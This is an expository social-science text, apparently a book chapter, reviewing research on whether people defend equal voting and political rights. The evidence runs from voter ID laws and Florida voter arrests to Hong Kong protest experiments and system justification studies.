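People's attachment to voting might be little more than habit or fear of what others think. There is strong evidence that social pressure raises turnout. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to tens of thousands of households. A letter that only urged people to do their civic duty raised turnout by about 2 percentage points. One that listed their own and their neighbors' voting records, and promised an updated list after the election, raised it by about 8 points.

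Much of what people call duty may therefore depend on others noticing whether they vote. If everyone came to think voting was pointless, neighbors would stop disapproving of those who stayed home, and turnout could fall quickly. Habit would probably fade more slowly, since a woman who has voted for 40 years may continue out of routine even if her grandchildren never start.

Neither habit nor social pressure fully explains the German results. Most Münster students didn't vote in student elections, so those who learned about the parties before casting a paid ballot can't have been following a habit of voting in them. Social pressure works mainly on visible behavior, so it gives people a reason to be seen at the polls but much less reason to privately turn down money for a right they won't use.

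In all these elections, the votes together still decided something, but one laboratory study also tested what happens when they don't. Participants could pay to take part in a shareholder vote, and they paid a significant premium although a rational person should have paid nothing extra. *Why Votes Have a Value*, an early version of the study, reports that the premium disappeared when the vote had no material consequences for them. It concludes that people enjoy belonging to a group that exercises power.

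*Why votes have value* (2014), the published version by Dittmann, Kübler and colleagues, instead emphasizes that people are overconfident and overestimate how often others make mistakes. A participant who thinks she judges companies better than everyone else will pay for a vote because she expects it to improve the decision. If this is why people value votes, they would pay less for one if they realized how little it changed. If people enjoy sharing in a group's power, they could still value a vote that they knew had a negligible effect, as long as the group decides something.

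On either account, a vote loses its value when the whole election decides nothing. But these were shareholders in an experiment, with no sense of civic duty and no history of being denied the vote. Citizens may also value an equal vote as a sign that they count as much as anyone else, and they could go on valuing it for that reason after it stopped having any practical effect. They would also have to notice that elections no longer decided anything before that could make them value their votes less.

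## Threats to the vote in the United States

Defending the right to vote can require more of a person than refusing to sell a vote, which means giving up only the money offered. She may have to spend a morning at the county office, risk arrest, or vote for a candidate she dislikes because the one she prefers would bend the rules. Many American states have tightened their voting rules since 2000, so researchers have been able to see who makes the effort.

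### Identification laws and the missing fall in turnout

Between 2006 and 2018, eleven states, mostly under Republican control, adopted strict voter identification laws. A voter without an accepted document can cast a provisional ballot, but officials count it only if she returns with identification within a few days. The requirement raises C, the trouble of voting, in the voting equation. Depending on the state, 5 to 19 percent of eligible voters lack an accepted document, and the share is higher among Black, Hispanic, young and poor citizens. Opponents therefore expected the laws to keep many of them from voting.

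Cantoni and Pons (2019), in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, followed the great majority of eligible Americans through the six national elections from 2008 to 2018. They compared how turnout changed in states that adopted a strict voter ID law and in states that didn't. The laws lowered turnout by an estimated 0.1 percentage points. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 2.8, but a comparison of neighboring counties across state borders ruled out a fall of more than 0.5 points. Turnout among non-white voters did not fall relative to turnout among white voters.

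One possible explanation is that the laws kept some people from voting but made others angry enough to turn out. Valentino and Neuner (2017) looked for this effect in *Why the Sky Didn't Fall*. In February 2014, they asked 750 White Americans how angry they would be if identification laws stopped eligible people from voting. On a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 1 (extremely angry), strong Democrats averaged 0.73 and strong Republicans 0.37. The angriest strong Democrats also scored almost 0.3 higher than the least angry on a 0-to-1 scale of how likely they were to vote and to volunteer to help others meet the new requirements. Among strong Republicans, anger made almost no difference to this score.

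People who plan to take part may simply get angrier about politics, so the researchers ran an online experiment that June with another 750 people. Each person read one of five invented news articles about the coming midterm election and then reported how angry the article made them.

| Subject of the article | Anger among all readers (0–1) | Anger among Democrats (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign money and turnout, with no mention of identification laws | 0.16 | 0.15 |
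| New identification rules | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| The rules may stop eligible people from voting | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| The rules will hit Black voters hardest | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| The rules prevent fraud | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Valentino and Neuner then counted how many of five signs of political involvement each person showed, such as being very likely to vote, attend a rally or volunteer. Among Democrats, the article about Black voters raised the average count by 0.4 compared with the article on campaign money. They estimated that anger accounted for 44 percent of the increase. Like the estimates for the climate cartoon, this one is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign how angry people became.

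The experiment also measured only what people said they would do. Emotions predict such intentions well, but *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout* points out that researchers know little about how emotions affect actual voting.

Large-scale counter-mobilization should have had other visible effects, but Cantoni and Pons found few. Strict ID laws did not increase campaign donations, or how often people reported attending meetings, putting up signs or volunteering. The one change was that non-white voters became 4.7 percentage points more likely to say a campaign had contacted them.

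That much extra campaigning could offset only a tiny loss in turnout. If each contact raised turnout by 2 points, as the plain civic-duty letter in Michigan did, the extra contacts would raise non-white turnout by 0.047 × 2, or about 0.1 points. If each contact worked as well as the letter that listed neighbors' voting records, the gain would still be just 0.4 points.

The small effect has a simpler explanation, which is that many people without identification were not going to vote anyway, and others could get a document in time. Suppose that 5 percent of eligible voters lack identification, that 30 percent of them would otherwise vote, and that a third of those would-be voters fail to get a document. Turnout then falls by:

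0.05 × 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.5 percentage points

A loss of that size is about the largest that fits the border comparison, and it fits without assuming that angry voters turned out to offset it. It would still matter to the people turned away. After Georgia began to require photo identification, voters without it became less likely to vote than those who had it.

### A purge and a series of arrests in Florida

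Identification laws don't affect most voters, so a threat to particular people better tests whether they will defend their own votes. In 2012 Florida tried to remove suspected non-citizens from its voter rolls. It formally challenged some of the people on its list, many of whom were citizens, and later abandoned the effort. Biggers and Smith (2018), in *Does threatening their franchise make registered voters more likely to participate?*, compared the people the state had challenged with others on the list it had not challenged. The challenged group became more likely to vote, particularly its Hispanic members.

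Reactance is psychologists' term for the tendency to want a freedom more when someone threatens to take it away. It would explain the result, but so might what people learned by responding to the challenge. A person who has just proved her citizenship to an election office knows that she is registered and that an election is coming. The state also chose whom to challenge, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

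Ten years later, another threat in Florida had the opposite effect. In 2018 voters had approved a measure restoring voting rights to people who had completed a felony sentence, except those convicted of murder or sexual offenses. The legislature then required people to pay any outstanding court fines and fees first. Since the state keeps no central record of these debts, many people could not find out whether they were allowed to vote. In August 2022 Governor Ron DeSantis announced the arrest of twenty people for voting illegally in 2020, though local officials had let them register. Footage that spread widely that October showed one man asking the police why he had been allowed to vote if he wasn't eligible.

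Morris, Puello and colleagues (2026), in *Policing the Polls*, matched prison records to voter records and identified 47,916 registered voters who had once been in a Florida prison. They compared them with other voters, giving more weight to those of similar age, race, party, neighborhood and registration date. The two groups had voted at similar rates in 2020. After the arrests, turnout among former prisoners was about 4 percentage points lower than expected in the August 2022 primary, 12 points lower that November and 20 points lower in November 2024. The November 2022 shortfall amounts to almost 6,000 votes.

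Fear may not explain the whole drop. For most of these people, 2020 was the first election after they regained the vote, and their enthusiasm may have faded. Others may have learned from the news that they were not eligible. However, Morris and colleagues found no similar drop among former prisoners in New York and Pennsylvania, and community organizers told them about widespread fear. Turnout also did not drop among people with felony records who had registered before 2019. They had regained their rights through an older, more complicated process, so they were probably more certain that they could vote.

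Certainty about eligibility may also explain why the two Florida threats had different effects. A citizen accused of being a foreigner knows the accusation is false, but a former prisoner who may have forgotten a court fee can't be sure she is eligible, and she faces arrest if she is wrong. The heavier penalty could account for some of the difference. But those who registered before 2019 had seen the same arrests and kept voting, which suggests that their confidence mattered.

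### Who gets angry and who gets frightened

This kind of confidence resembles internal efficacy. Valentino and other colleagues had earlier studied how internal efficacy shapes people's response to a threat, using a panel survey that interviewed the same Americans between 1990 and 1992. They counted a person as threatened if she expected one candidate to win the presidency but thought his rival would handle most of six issues better, including the economy and health care.

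The researchers propose that a threatened person who feels competent in politics tends to become angry, because she thinks she can do something about the threat. Her anger then makes her more willing to spend time and effort on politics. A person who feels less competent is less likely to become angry. She may be just as afraid, but fear did not connect efficacy to participation in the way that anger did. External efficacy did not work through emotions at all. The researchers think this is because it is a judgment about government rather than about oneself.

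In a hypothetical case, two women receive a letter saying that the county will cancel their voter registration unless they reply within 30 days. Neither expects officials to care about her. One knows that the letter is a mistake, knows which office to call, and is furious. The other is alarmed and wants to keep her vote, but she worries for a week, wonders whether the county might be right, and loses her vote because she never replies.

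On this account, people who feel incompetent may fail to defend a right they value. But the evidence for the mechanism is modest. Anger accounted for only about a tenth of the link between internal efficacy and participation among threatened people, and it mattered mainly for younger citizens who had not yet formed a habit of voting. A later experiment also casts doubt on the claim about external efficacy, because changing people's external efficacy affected their anger, while internal efficacy had no significant effect of its own.

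Anger about a threat to the vote may not be enough to make people act. Magni (2015) studied reactions to the economic crisis that began in 2008 and found that anger increased political attention and participation among people with high efficacy but decreased both among people with low efficacy. If the same is true of threats to voting rights, publicizing a threat could widen the gap between people who defend their rights and people who don't.

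Organizations can make up for a lack of confidence by telling people what their rights are and helping with the paperwork. But the arrests in Florida frightened organizers too. Some told Morris and colleagues that they had cut back their work with former prisoners for fear of putting them in danger or getting into legal trouble themselves.

### Voting against candidates who break the rules

Most threats to equal political rights come without personal notice to the people affected. For example, a politician may propose to redraw districts or ignore a court, and voters can stop him by electing someone else. Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how many voters would do so in *Democracy in America?*

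They began with a model of the choice. On a single issue, such as taxes, a voter's reward from electing a candidate is:

u = −α(x − c)² − δM

Here x is the policy she wants, c is the candidate's policy, and α is how much she cares about the issue. M is 1 if the candidate takes an undemocratic position and 0 if he doesn't, and δ is how much she minds that.

Suppose policies run from 0 to 10, α is 1 and δ is 2. A voter who wants 5.3 is choosing between candidates at 4 and 6. The candidate at 6 is closer to her views and has a policy advantage of 1.3² − 0.7² = 1.2. If he takes an undemocratic position, he loses 2, so she votes for his opponent. If the candidates are instead at 2 and 8, the one at 8 has an advantage of 3.3² − 2.7² = 3.6. This is more than 2, so she votes for him despite his undemocratic position. She minds that position as much as before, but voting against him would now mean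 a greater loss on policy.

In a nationally representative survey in 2018, 1,691 Americans chose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. Graham and Svolik randomly varied each candidate's party, policies, age, profession and other traits. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position. For example, he supported closing polling stations in areas that favored the other party, or said that a governor from his own party should ignore court rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The survey described these positions in neutral language.

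| Choices included | Vote share lost by the undemocratic candidate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 11.7 points |
| The voter saw little policy difference between the candidates | 12.9 points |
| The voter strongly preferred one candidate's policies | 3.0 points |
| Pairs with combinations of party and policy typical of real elections | 3.5 points |

Each lost vote goes to the opponent, so losing 3.5 points reduces a candidate's lead by 7. That would defeat a candidate who expected 52 percent of the vote, but not one who expected 60 percent. Many American legislators represent districts that are safe for their party, so they could take such positions with little fear of losing to the other party.

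Only about 13 percent of respondents were willing to abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position when that meant voting for the other party. Ignorance doesn't explain this weak response, because most respondents had correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier. Supporters of both parties punished the other side's candidates more than their own. Voters also punished candidates more for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for breaking democratic rules.

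Choices between invented candidates can be a poor guide to real elections. Incerti compared experiments on corruption and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in surveys but nothing in field experiments with real voters. But Graham and Svolik's respondents had to weigh democracy against party and policy, which made it harder to give the admirable answer without giving up something else they wanted. Asking about only one race may also understate people's willingness to punish undemocratic candidates. When other researchers let people vote in several races on the same ballot, the penalty rose from 11 to about 18 percent, perhaps because people could reject one candidate and still support their party elsewhere.

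A real election in Montana produced similar results. The day before a 2017 special election for Congress, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Most of the state's registered voters were absentee voters who had already cast their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted the next day. Only politically moderate precincts turned against the candidate across party lines, while party loyalty outweighed the assault in strongly partisan ones.

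These results concern defending democratic rules for everyone, which is harder than defending one's own vote. Nobody in the survey stood to lose the right to vote, but respondents were more likely to object to closing polling stations when the proposal came from the other party's candidate and would reduce their own side's influence. Some of the apparent partisan double standard may therefore be people defending their own equal say while neglecting other people's.

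The experiment sorted voters by party and policy rather than by efficacy, so it does not show whether people who feel powerless defend the rules less. Either result is consistent with the model. If a voter thinks government ignores her whoever wins, she may care less about policy (a lower α) and have less to lose by punishing her own party's candidate for breaking the rules. But she may also think the rules never did much for her, and so care less about them (a lower δ).

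### Low efficacy and populist parties

People who feel ignored can also vote for parties that attack the political system. Magni found that anger about the economic crisis increased support for anti-system parties, which appealed to angry voters by refusing to compromise. Anger also made people more willing to risk voting for them. The published version, *It's the emotions, Stupid!* (2017), links support for populist parties to this anger and to low political efficacy. Anger may therefore lead some people with low efficacy to stay home and others to vote for populists.

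Other European evidence is consistent with this. In surveys from 2017, people who felt they had little control over their own lives were more likely to support populist parties of the left and right. A Spanish panel from 2014 to 2016 linked support for populism to anger about the crisis but not to fear. However, populist parties may cause some of the feelings that seem to explain their success. Marx found that populist attacks on elites stir up emotions, so listening to populists may be what makes some voters angry.

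These voters may want more say, or they may be ready to give up democratic rules for results, and the difference matters for equal rights. *Populism and Vote Choice*, which pools 22 studies from ten countries, supports the first explanation. Populist messages overall raised a candidate's vote share only slightly. Attacks on elites did not win votes, but promises to return power to the people did, especially among voters who already distrusted elites. The stronger demand for reform that Pew found among people with low efficacy is also consistent with the idea that they want more say.

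There is less direct evidence that people with low efficacy would accept violations of democratic rules to get what they want. A taste for risk and a dislike of compromise could make them impatient with courts and legislatures that stand in their way. In a Polish experiment similar to Graham and Svolik's, people who put less weight on liberal democratic norms punished violations less, but that does not show that people with low efficacy put less weight on those norms.

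The same voter could also fit both descriptions. A governor who ignores a court can claim to be carrying out the will of the people, and Graham and Svolik note that supporters can often defend a single violation as majority rule. Someone who has felt unheard for years might welcome him as the first politician to give her a say, without thinking she was giving anything up. Her response to a plan to close polling stations in the other party's areas would be more revealing, because a demand for an equal say can't justify taking influence from other citizens.

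## Protest in Hong Kong when success looked unlikely

People in Hong Kong could not vote for the head of their government. A committee of 1,200 people, widely seen as loyal to Beijing, chose the leader instead. Many residents who wanted an equal say marched for it every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return from Britain to China in 1997.

The marches sometimes worked. In 2003 about half a million people protested against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it. In 2014 hundreds of thousands marched, and protesters then occupied streets for months in the Umbrella Movement, but they did not win the right to nominate and elect their own leader. In 2016 that goal still looked distant, and police had used batons and tear gas on people who demanded it.

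### Marching when others stay home

A person deciding whether to march has to guess what everyone else will do. If expecting a larger turnout makes her more willing to go, protest is a game of strategic complements; if it makes her less willing, protest is a game of strategic substitutes.

Both can happen in the same protest. Suppose ten tenants want to see a minister, who will meet them only if at least six turn up. The meeting is worth $100 to one of the tenants, who would lose $30 in wages by turning up.

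| Others she expects | If she stays home | If she goes | Her gain from going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No meeting | No meeting | −$30 |
| 5 | No meeting | Meeting | +$70 |
| 8 | Meeting | Meeting | −$30 |

If she expected two others to go but hears that five are going, she has a new reason to join them. If she then hears that eight are going, she can stay at work and still get the meeting.

Danger can also make people more or less willing to join a protest as it grows. If the police always arrest two people, each protester's risk of arrest is two in three in a group of three and two in nine in a group of nine. But the police might ignore three people and break up a crowd of nine.

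Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested which effect was stronger among 1,234 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A week before the 2016 march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and had them guess what share of the other students in the study planned to, with a small bonus for a good guess. About 17 percent were planning to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true share, and two weeks after it they asked all the students whether they had gone.

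The news raised the expectations of students who had guessed too low and lowered those of students who had guessed too high. The published percentages imply these numbers of marchers:

| Student's first guess | Marched, among those not told | Marched, among those told |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march after learning that more of their peers were going than they had thought, and more likely to march if they learned that fewer were. The march was therefore a game of strategic substitutes for these students. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected attendance lowered a student's own chance of going by about half a percentage point.

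The result is based on only 37 marchers. The fall in the first row is statistically significant only by a loose standard. The rise in the second row is clearer, but it depends on a comparison group in which one of 113 students marched. If three more had marched, the estimated effect would have dropped from 6.4 points to 3.7. But the results from the two groups support the same conclusion, and the combined result is much harder to attribute to chance.

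### Why a smaller march attracted some students

Students thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed, so hearing that many others would go should have raised their collective efficacy, their belief that the movement could reach its goals. But hearing this made them less likely to join. Believing that their group can win evidently does not always make people more likely to act.

Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, like the tenants' meeting, the march may have needed a certain number of people to show that the movement was alive, so each person felt less needed as the expected crowd grew. In support of this, more altruistic students were more likely to march than others with similar politics. Second, students thought a larger march was more likely to bring a crackdown. Third, marching in a small crowd shows more commitment than marching in a large one.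 The friends of students who marched after learning that attendance would be low held stronger anti-government views than other marchers' friends.

The first explanation has the same weakness as the voting equation. About 26,000 people marched in 2016, so one more or fewer could hardly have mattered, and a student would have to overestimate her own effect to be motivated by it. The researchers did not ask students whether they thought their own presence would be decisive, so the experiment shows how people respond to news about others but not how much influence they felt they had.

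The Hong Kong study also offers little evidence about sudden uprisings. Cantoni and colleagues expect people to be less likely to protest when they think more others will, mainly in long-running movements under governments that allow some protest. Where any protest is illegal and a crackdown is certain, a bigger crowd offers safety, so expecting a larger turnout probably makes people more likely to join.

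### Paying students to attend once

The same research group then tested whether going to one march leads people to go to another. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) followed 849 students at the same university. The researchers offered some students HK$350, about $45, to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. Others received a similar offer to count passengers in the metro, or no offer.

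The offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points. In 2018, when nobody received money, students who had received the offer were still about 5 points more likely to march. This implies that attending the first march because of the offer raised a student's chance of attending the next by nearly 50 points.

The lasting effect depended on classmates. The researchers had varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer:

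- where three-quarters did, it raised attendance in 2018 by about 8 points
- where half did, it raised attendance by about 3 points
- where almost nobody else did, attendance was slightly lower than without the offer, possibly by chance

Students in the first two groups also reported making more new or closer friends who were politically active. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that students' political preferences or expectations about Hong Kong's future changed in line with their attendance, though these estimates are imprecise. If students had kept protesting because taking part made them feel more influential, those who went without their classmates should have come back too.

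Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that a movement that wants long-term commitment gets it "through social groups". This is compatible with the 2016 result, because a student who learns that her friends will march has people to go with, whereas news that thousands of strangers will march makes her feel less needed.

These marches were legal and peaceful, and nobody faced charges for attending in 2017 or 2018. Friends might do less to keep people marching if marchers were likely to go to prison.

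### Feeling needed without expecting to win

Social psychologists have mostly asked protesters about their motives rather than run experiments that change their beliefs. In 2008, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears pooled earlier studies and found that a sense of injustice, identification with the group or movement, and the belief that the group could succeed each predicted collective action. The effect of believing the group could succeed was positive on average but varied a great deal between studies. A larger synthesis by Agostini and van Zomeren in 2021 added moral conviction as a fourth motive.

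Some of the variation may arise because "efficacy" covers several beliefs. Participative efficacy is the belief that one's own contribution adds something to what the group achieves. A member of a large union who is certain that a strike will succeed with or without her has high collective efficacy but low participative efficacy. Conversely, a member of a struggling group of twelve may doubt that the group will win but still feel that it needs her.

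This distinction could help explain the 2016 experiment. Learning that few others will march makes success look less likely, but it may make a student feel that her own participation matters more.

Li (2023) points out in *Understanding non-normative civil resistance under repression* that most research on protest comes from Western democracies, where protesting is fairly safe. For *Resistance in Repressive Contexts*, Ayanian, Tausch and colleagues (2020) instead surveyed people connected to protest movements in Russia (305 people), Ukraine (136), Hong Kong (115) and Turkey (296). The Hong Kong survey began in November 2014, during the Umbrella Movement. The table shows, for the Hong Kong and Ukraine samples, how strongly different motives correlated with the intention to protest again.

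| Motive | Hong Kong | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the protests will achieve their political goals | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Believing the protests will build the movement | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Believing one's own contribution matters | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Feeling morally obliged to take part | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Identifying with the movement | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Expecting to win was the weakest of the five motives in both places. When Ayanian and colleagues combined all four samples and analyzed the motives together, expecting to win no longer predicted the intention to protest. The other four motives still did, as did outrage at how the authorities treated protesters.

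Moral obligation resembles D, the duty term in the voting equation. Earlier evidence left it unclear whether people still feel a sense of duty when they think they have no influence. In the combined samples, people felt more obliged to protest if they thought their own contribution mattered, but not if they thought the movement would win. People may therefore still feel a duty to protest when they expect to lose, but feel it less if they come to think their own part makes no difference.

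On average, however, the Hong Kong protesters rated their chances of achieving their political goals at 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, above the midpoint. The Russian sample is a better test of protest without expected success, because its average was 2.60. In that sample, people who were more optimistic about winning felt slightly less obliged to take part, perhaps because they thought others would succeed without them.

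The surveys also probably missed people who had concluded that protest was pointless and dropped out, because the researchers looked for people who were already involved or likely to become involved. Among those who remained, it's not surprising that hope of winning didn't distinguish the keen from the less keen. The surveys also measured intentions at a single moment, and someone who has already decided to march may then tell herself that she is obliged to.

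Testimonies from Holocaust survivors who had joined the armed resistance also support the idea that resistance can have goals besides victory. *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (Ayanian, Adra and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of these testimonies. The survivors did not think of their actions as ineffective. They judged their actions by whether they had harmed the enemy in any way they could or kept their dignity, even when they didn't expect to live to see the outcome.

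Cantoni and colleagues asked 59 people why they had joined the 2017 march in Hong Kong. Of these, 28 said they believed the march would produce political change, and 27 said being politically active was an important part of who they were.

### The "nothing to lose" hypothesis

People who think peaceful protest is useless might turn to violence or lawbreaking because they have nothing to lose. In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues reported evidence that partly fits this idea. As Ayanian and colleagues summarize it, people's belief that their group could succeed was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their intention to take more radical action.

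A negative relationship doesn't show that feeling powerless makes people violent. Someone who already favors violence has a motive to describe peaceful methods as useless. Repression could also produce both attitudes, since protesters beaten by police may lose faith in peaceful protest and turn violent.

Answers about violence are also less reliable than answers about marching. When Cantoni and colleagues asked some students directly whether they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, about 22 percent said yes. Other students answered by a method that hid their individual responses, and the estimated share among them was about 39 percent. The same method did not significantly change reported support for independence. Direct questions may therefore miss many of the people the hypothesis is about.

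The name of the hypothesis is misleading. Suppose a woman thinks marches have a 30 percent chance of working and riots 10 percent. If she loses all faith in marches, riots become the better option, but only because she still thinks they might work. If she expected nothing to work, she would have no such reason to riot, and she would still have her job and her freedom to lose. She could just as easily fall silent, as some communities have for decades.

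People under the same repression can also respond in opposite ways. The 2025 review by Ayanian and colleagues describes interview evidence that some senior members of Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood responded to massacres by becoming less confrontational, drawing on older stories of patience and endurance. Younger members, who did not share those memories, became more confrontational.

### Defending a right and losing it

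In June 2019 Hong Kong's government tried to pass a bill that would have allowed it to send suspects to mainland China for trial. A reported two million of the city's seven million people marched against the bill, according to Jacobin's *Everything You Need to Know About the Hong Kong Protests* (2019). The government suspended the bill and apologized. Protests continued for months, and many ended in clashes with the police. The protesters' demands included a free vote for the city's leader.

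A study of activists that year, which the 2025 review also covers, found that those who had more exposure to police violence seemed to feel less fear. The researchers attributed this to Hong Kong's long tradition of protest and its strong civic groups, which could support people who got into trouble.

Beijing then imposed a national security law, which took effect on 30 June 2020. The police later charged 47 opposition figures with subversion over an unofficial primary election. In 2021 Beijing also reduced the share of Hong Kong's legislators directly elected from local districts, from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90, and required a government committee to vet every candidate.

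A large part of Hong Kong's population defended its political rights but lost many of them anyway, because Beijing did not depend on the city's voters or need their cooperation enough to give way. Some students had expected larger protests to make a crackdown more likely. They had reason to think so, although nobody can know whether Beijing would have left the old rules alone if fewer people had marched.

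Turnout in Hong Kong's legislative elections fell from 58 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2021. Some voters may have concluded that the election decided too little to be worth voting in. Others had no candidate left to vote for or stayed home in protest, so the lower turnout doesn't show that people had stopped valuing an equal vote.

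## Giving up a right without a fight: an Appalachian valley and online privacy

Unlike the protesters in Hong Kong, some people had full voting rights for decades but rarely used them to challenge a company that dominated their lives. They may have been content, afraid or convinced that nothing would help, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

### One company's hold on a mining valley

The Clear Fork Valley lies in coal-mining mountains on the Tennessee-Kentucky border. According to the conference paper *Extending Gaventa*, a multinational corporation, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal. The company was British when the researcher John Gaventa first went there around 1970. Residents were poor, but they could vote. They could have tried to elect county officials who would tax the company more heavily, yet for a long time they didn't challenge it.

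Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, returns to the question behind his 1980 book on the valley, which was why people stay quiet where inequality is so glaring that one would expect them to rebel. His answer built on the work of the political theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguished three levels of power:

- Winning open conflicts: both sides make demands, and the side with more money, votes or force wins.
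- Keeping issues off the agenda: people have a complaint, but they are afraid to raise it or no official will take it up.
- Shaping what people think possible: people come to accept their situation as natural, and may even defend it.

Open conflict in the region is well documented. In the early 1930s, for example, coal operators and local authorities broke a miners' strike in southeastern Kentucky.

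Keeping issues off the agenda takes less effort, because a company that controls land and jobs can discourage complaints without answering them. Suppose a miner's wife thinks it is unjust that the company doesn't pay more tax. If she complains, there is a 1 percent chance that her family will gain $2,000 worth of better schooling, and a 5 percent chance that her husband will lose a job worth $3,000 a year. Her expected gain is $20 and her expected loss is $150, so she says nothing. A secret ballot protects her from punishment for her vote, but it doesn't help if no candidate proposes to raise the tax.

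It is hardest to show that power shaped what people thought possible, because someone who has accepted her situation behaves much like someone who is afraid. Gaventa recalls that many homes had pictures of Franklin Roosevelt, John Kennedy and the union leader John L. Lewis on the walls. People who admired a union leader had probably not accepted everything their employers did.

In 1990 the anthropologist James Scott made a broader objection, that no system of power secures complete consent and that Gaventa may have missed resistance that people hid from researchers and local elites. Scott was more puzzled by why people with so little power so often act as if they could win. Gaventa calls this one of the most useful criticisms of his book, though he warns that Scott's question can lead researchers to exaggerate what small local protests achieve.

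### How residents began to organize

Two large community groups later formed in the region, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky. Both grew out of research by activists who documented how unequally land was divided and used their findings to mobilize residents. The groups began small, in communities that mining companies tightly controlled, and expanded across their states. They fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. Other residents set up community land trusts, ran their own radio stations or staged sit-ins against mining that removed whole mountaintops.

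People may have learned something new from the research about who owned the land, or gained figures to use against officials who had ignored them. The research also brought together neighbors who might each have thought they were alone in complaining. Gaventa doesn't separate these effects, but all three would make a challenge seem more likely to succeed.

Organizing did not end the valley's poverty or outside ownership. By 2018 the mineral rights appeared to have passed from British to American and then Chinese owners, and most mining jobs were gone. In 2016 about 80 percent of voters in the four counties that include parts of the valley chose Donald Trump. Gaventa argues that presidential elections reveal little about local resistance, which grew over the same decades. He is replying to commentators, who often took such results to mean that poor rural areas had embraced authoritarian politics.

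The valley's example shows that people who rarely use their votes against a powerful company can still organize when they see a way to do so. We can't tell from one valley how common this kind of silence is.

### Whether powerless people come to approve of the system

A stronger claim is that feeling powerless makes people regard the system as fair. If so, powerless people might not defend an equal say even when they have a good chance of keeping it. The claim comes from system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see their society as good and legitimate, sometimes against their own interests. People find it distressing to believe that they are unfairly disadvantaged and can do nothing about it, and deciding that the arrangement is fair relieves the distress.

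Five studies in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) support the claim. In the first, a survey of a national sample of American employees, those who depended more on their jobs financially saw their supervisors as more legitimate. In the second, also a survey, people who generally felt more powerless saw the economic system as more legitimate.

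Neither survey shows which came first. An employee who thinks her boss is fair may turn down other jobs and become more dependent on the one she has.

The other three studies were experiments. In one, which Krakovsky (2015) describes in an article for Stanford's business school, participants wrote about a time when they had felt either powerless or powerful. They then read statistics on inequality, such as the gap between men's and women's pay, and chose between an explanation that blamed the system and one that justified the status quo, for instance that women earn less because they choose to leave the workforce. People who had recalled feeling powerless were more likely to choose the explanation that justified the status quo. The last experiment found that experiencing powerlessness also made people see government authorities as more legitimate.

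Van der Toorn's *The legitimation of inequality* summarizes earlier experiments on dependence on a particular authority. Participants who depended more on an authority saw it as more legitimate and complied more readily with its further requests. They also viewed their outcomes more favorably than less dependent participants did, although the outcomes were identical.

A small attempt to repeat the 2015 findings in Japan failed. In *A sense of power and system justification*, Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues (2019) surveyed 91 students and found a correlation of 0.083 between feeling powerful and justifying the system, which is close to zero and in the opposite direction from the prediction. They then asked 53 other students to recall either having power over someone or being under someone's power. On a scale from 1 to 6, system justification averaged 3.47 among students who recalled being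 under someone's power and 3.42 among the rest. This difference of about 0.1 standard deviations could easily be due to chance.

With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Its result is therefore evidence against a large effect of powerlessness but not against a modest one.

### Large surveys of disadvantaged people

*Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) compared how legitimate low-status and high-status people considered the system, using two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in total. In most cases, low-status people saw the system as less legitimate than high-status people did, or there was practically no difference. This is evidence against the idea that disadvantage generally leads people to approve of the system.

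Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues then collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries for *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020). Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, from the worst-off people in their country to the best-off. They also answered questions about whether society is fair, whether they trust the government and institutions, and whether differences in power and status are legitimate. People on the top rung scored higher on legitimacy than people on the bottom rung by about 15 percent of the full scale, which would be about 0.9 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

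The researchers also tested eight conditions that might reverse the pattern, including high inequality, strong civil liberties and a belief that the social hierarchy is stable, but none did. Most of the samples were university students, who may not be typical of people with low status, but Brandt's earlier surveys were representative and had results in the same direction.

These surveys don't directly contradict the experiments, because having low status is different from feeling powerless. A poor woman who belongs to a strong union, for example, may feel powerful. Brandt and Kuppens's estimate even compares people with a similar sense of power in their dealings with others. But the two often go together, so if feeling powerless kept most disadvantaged people loyal to the system, that loyalty should have shown up in the surveys.

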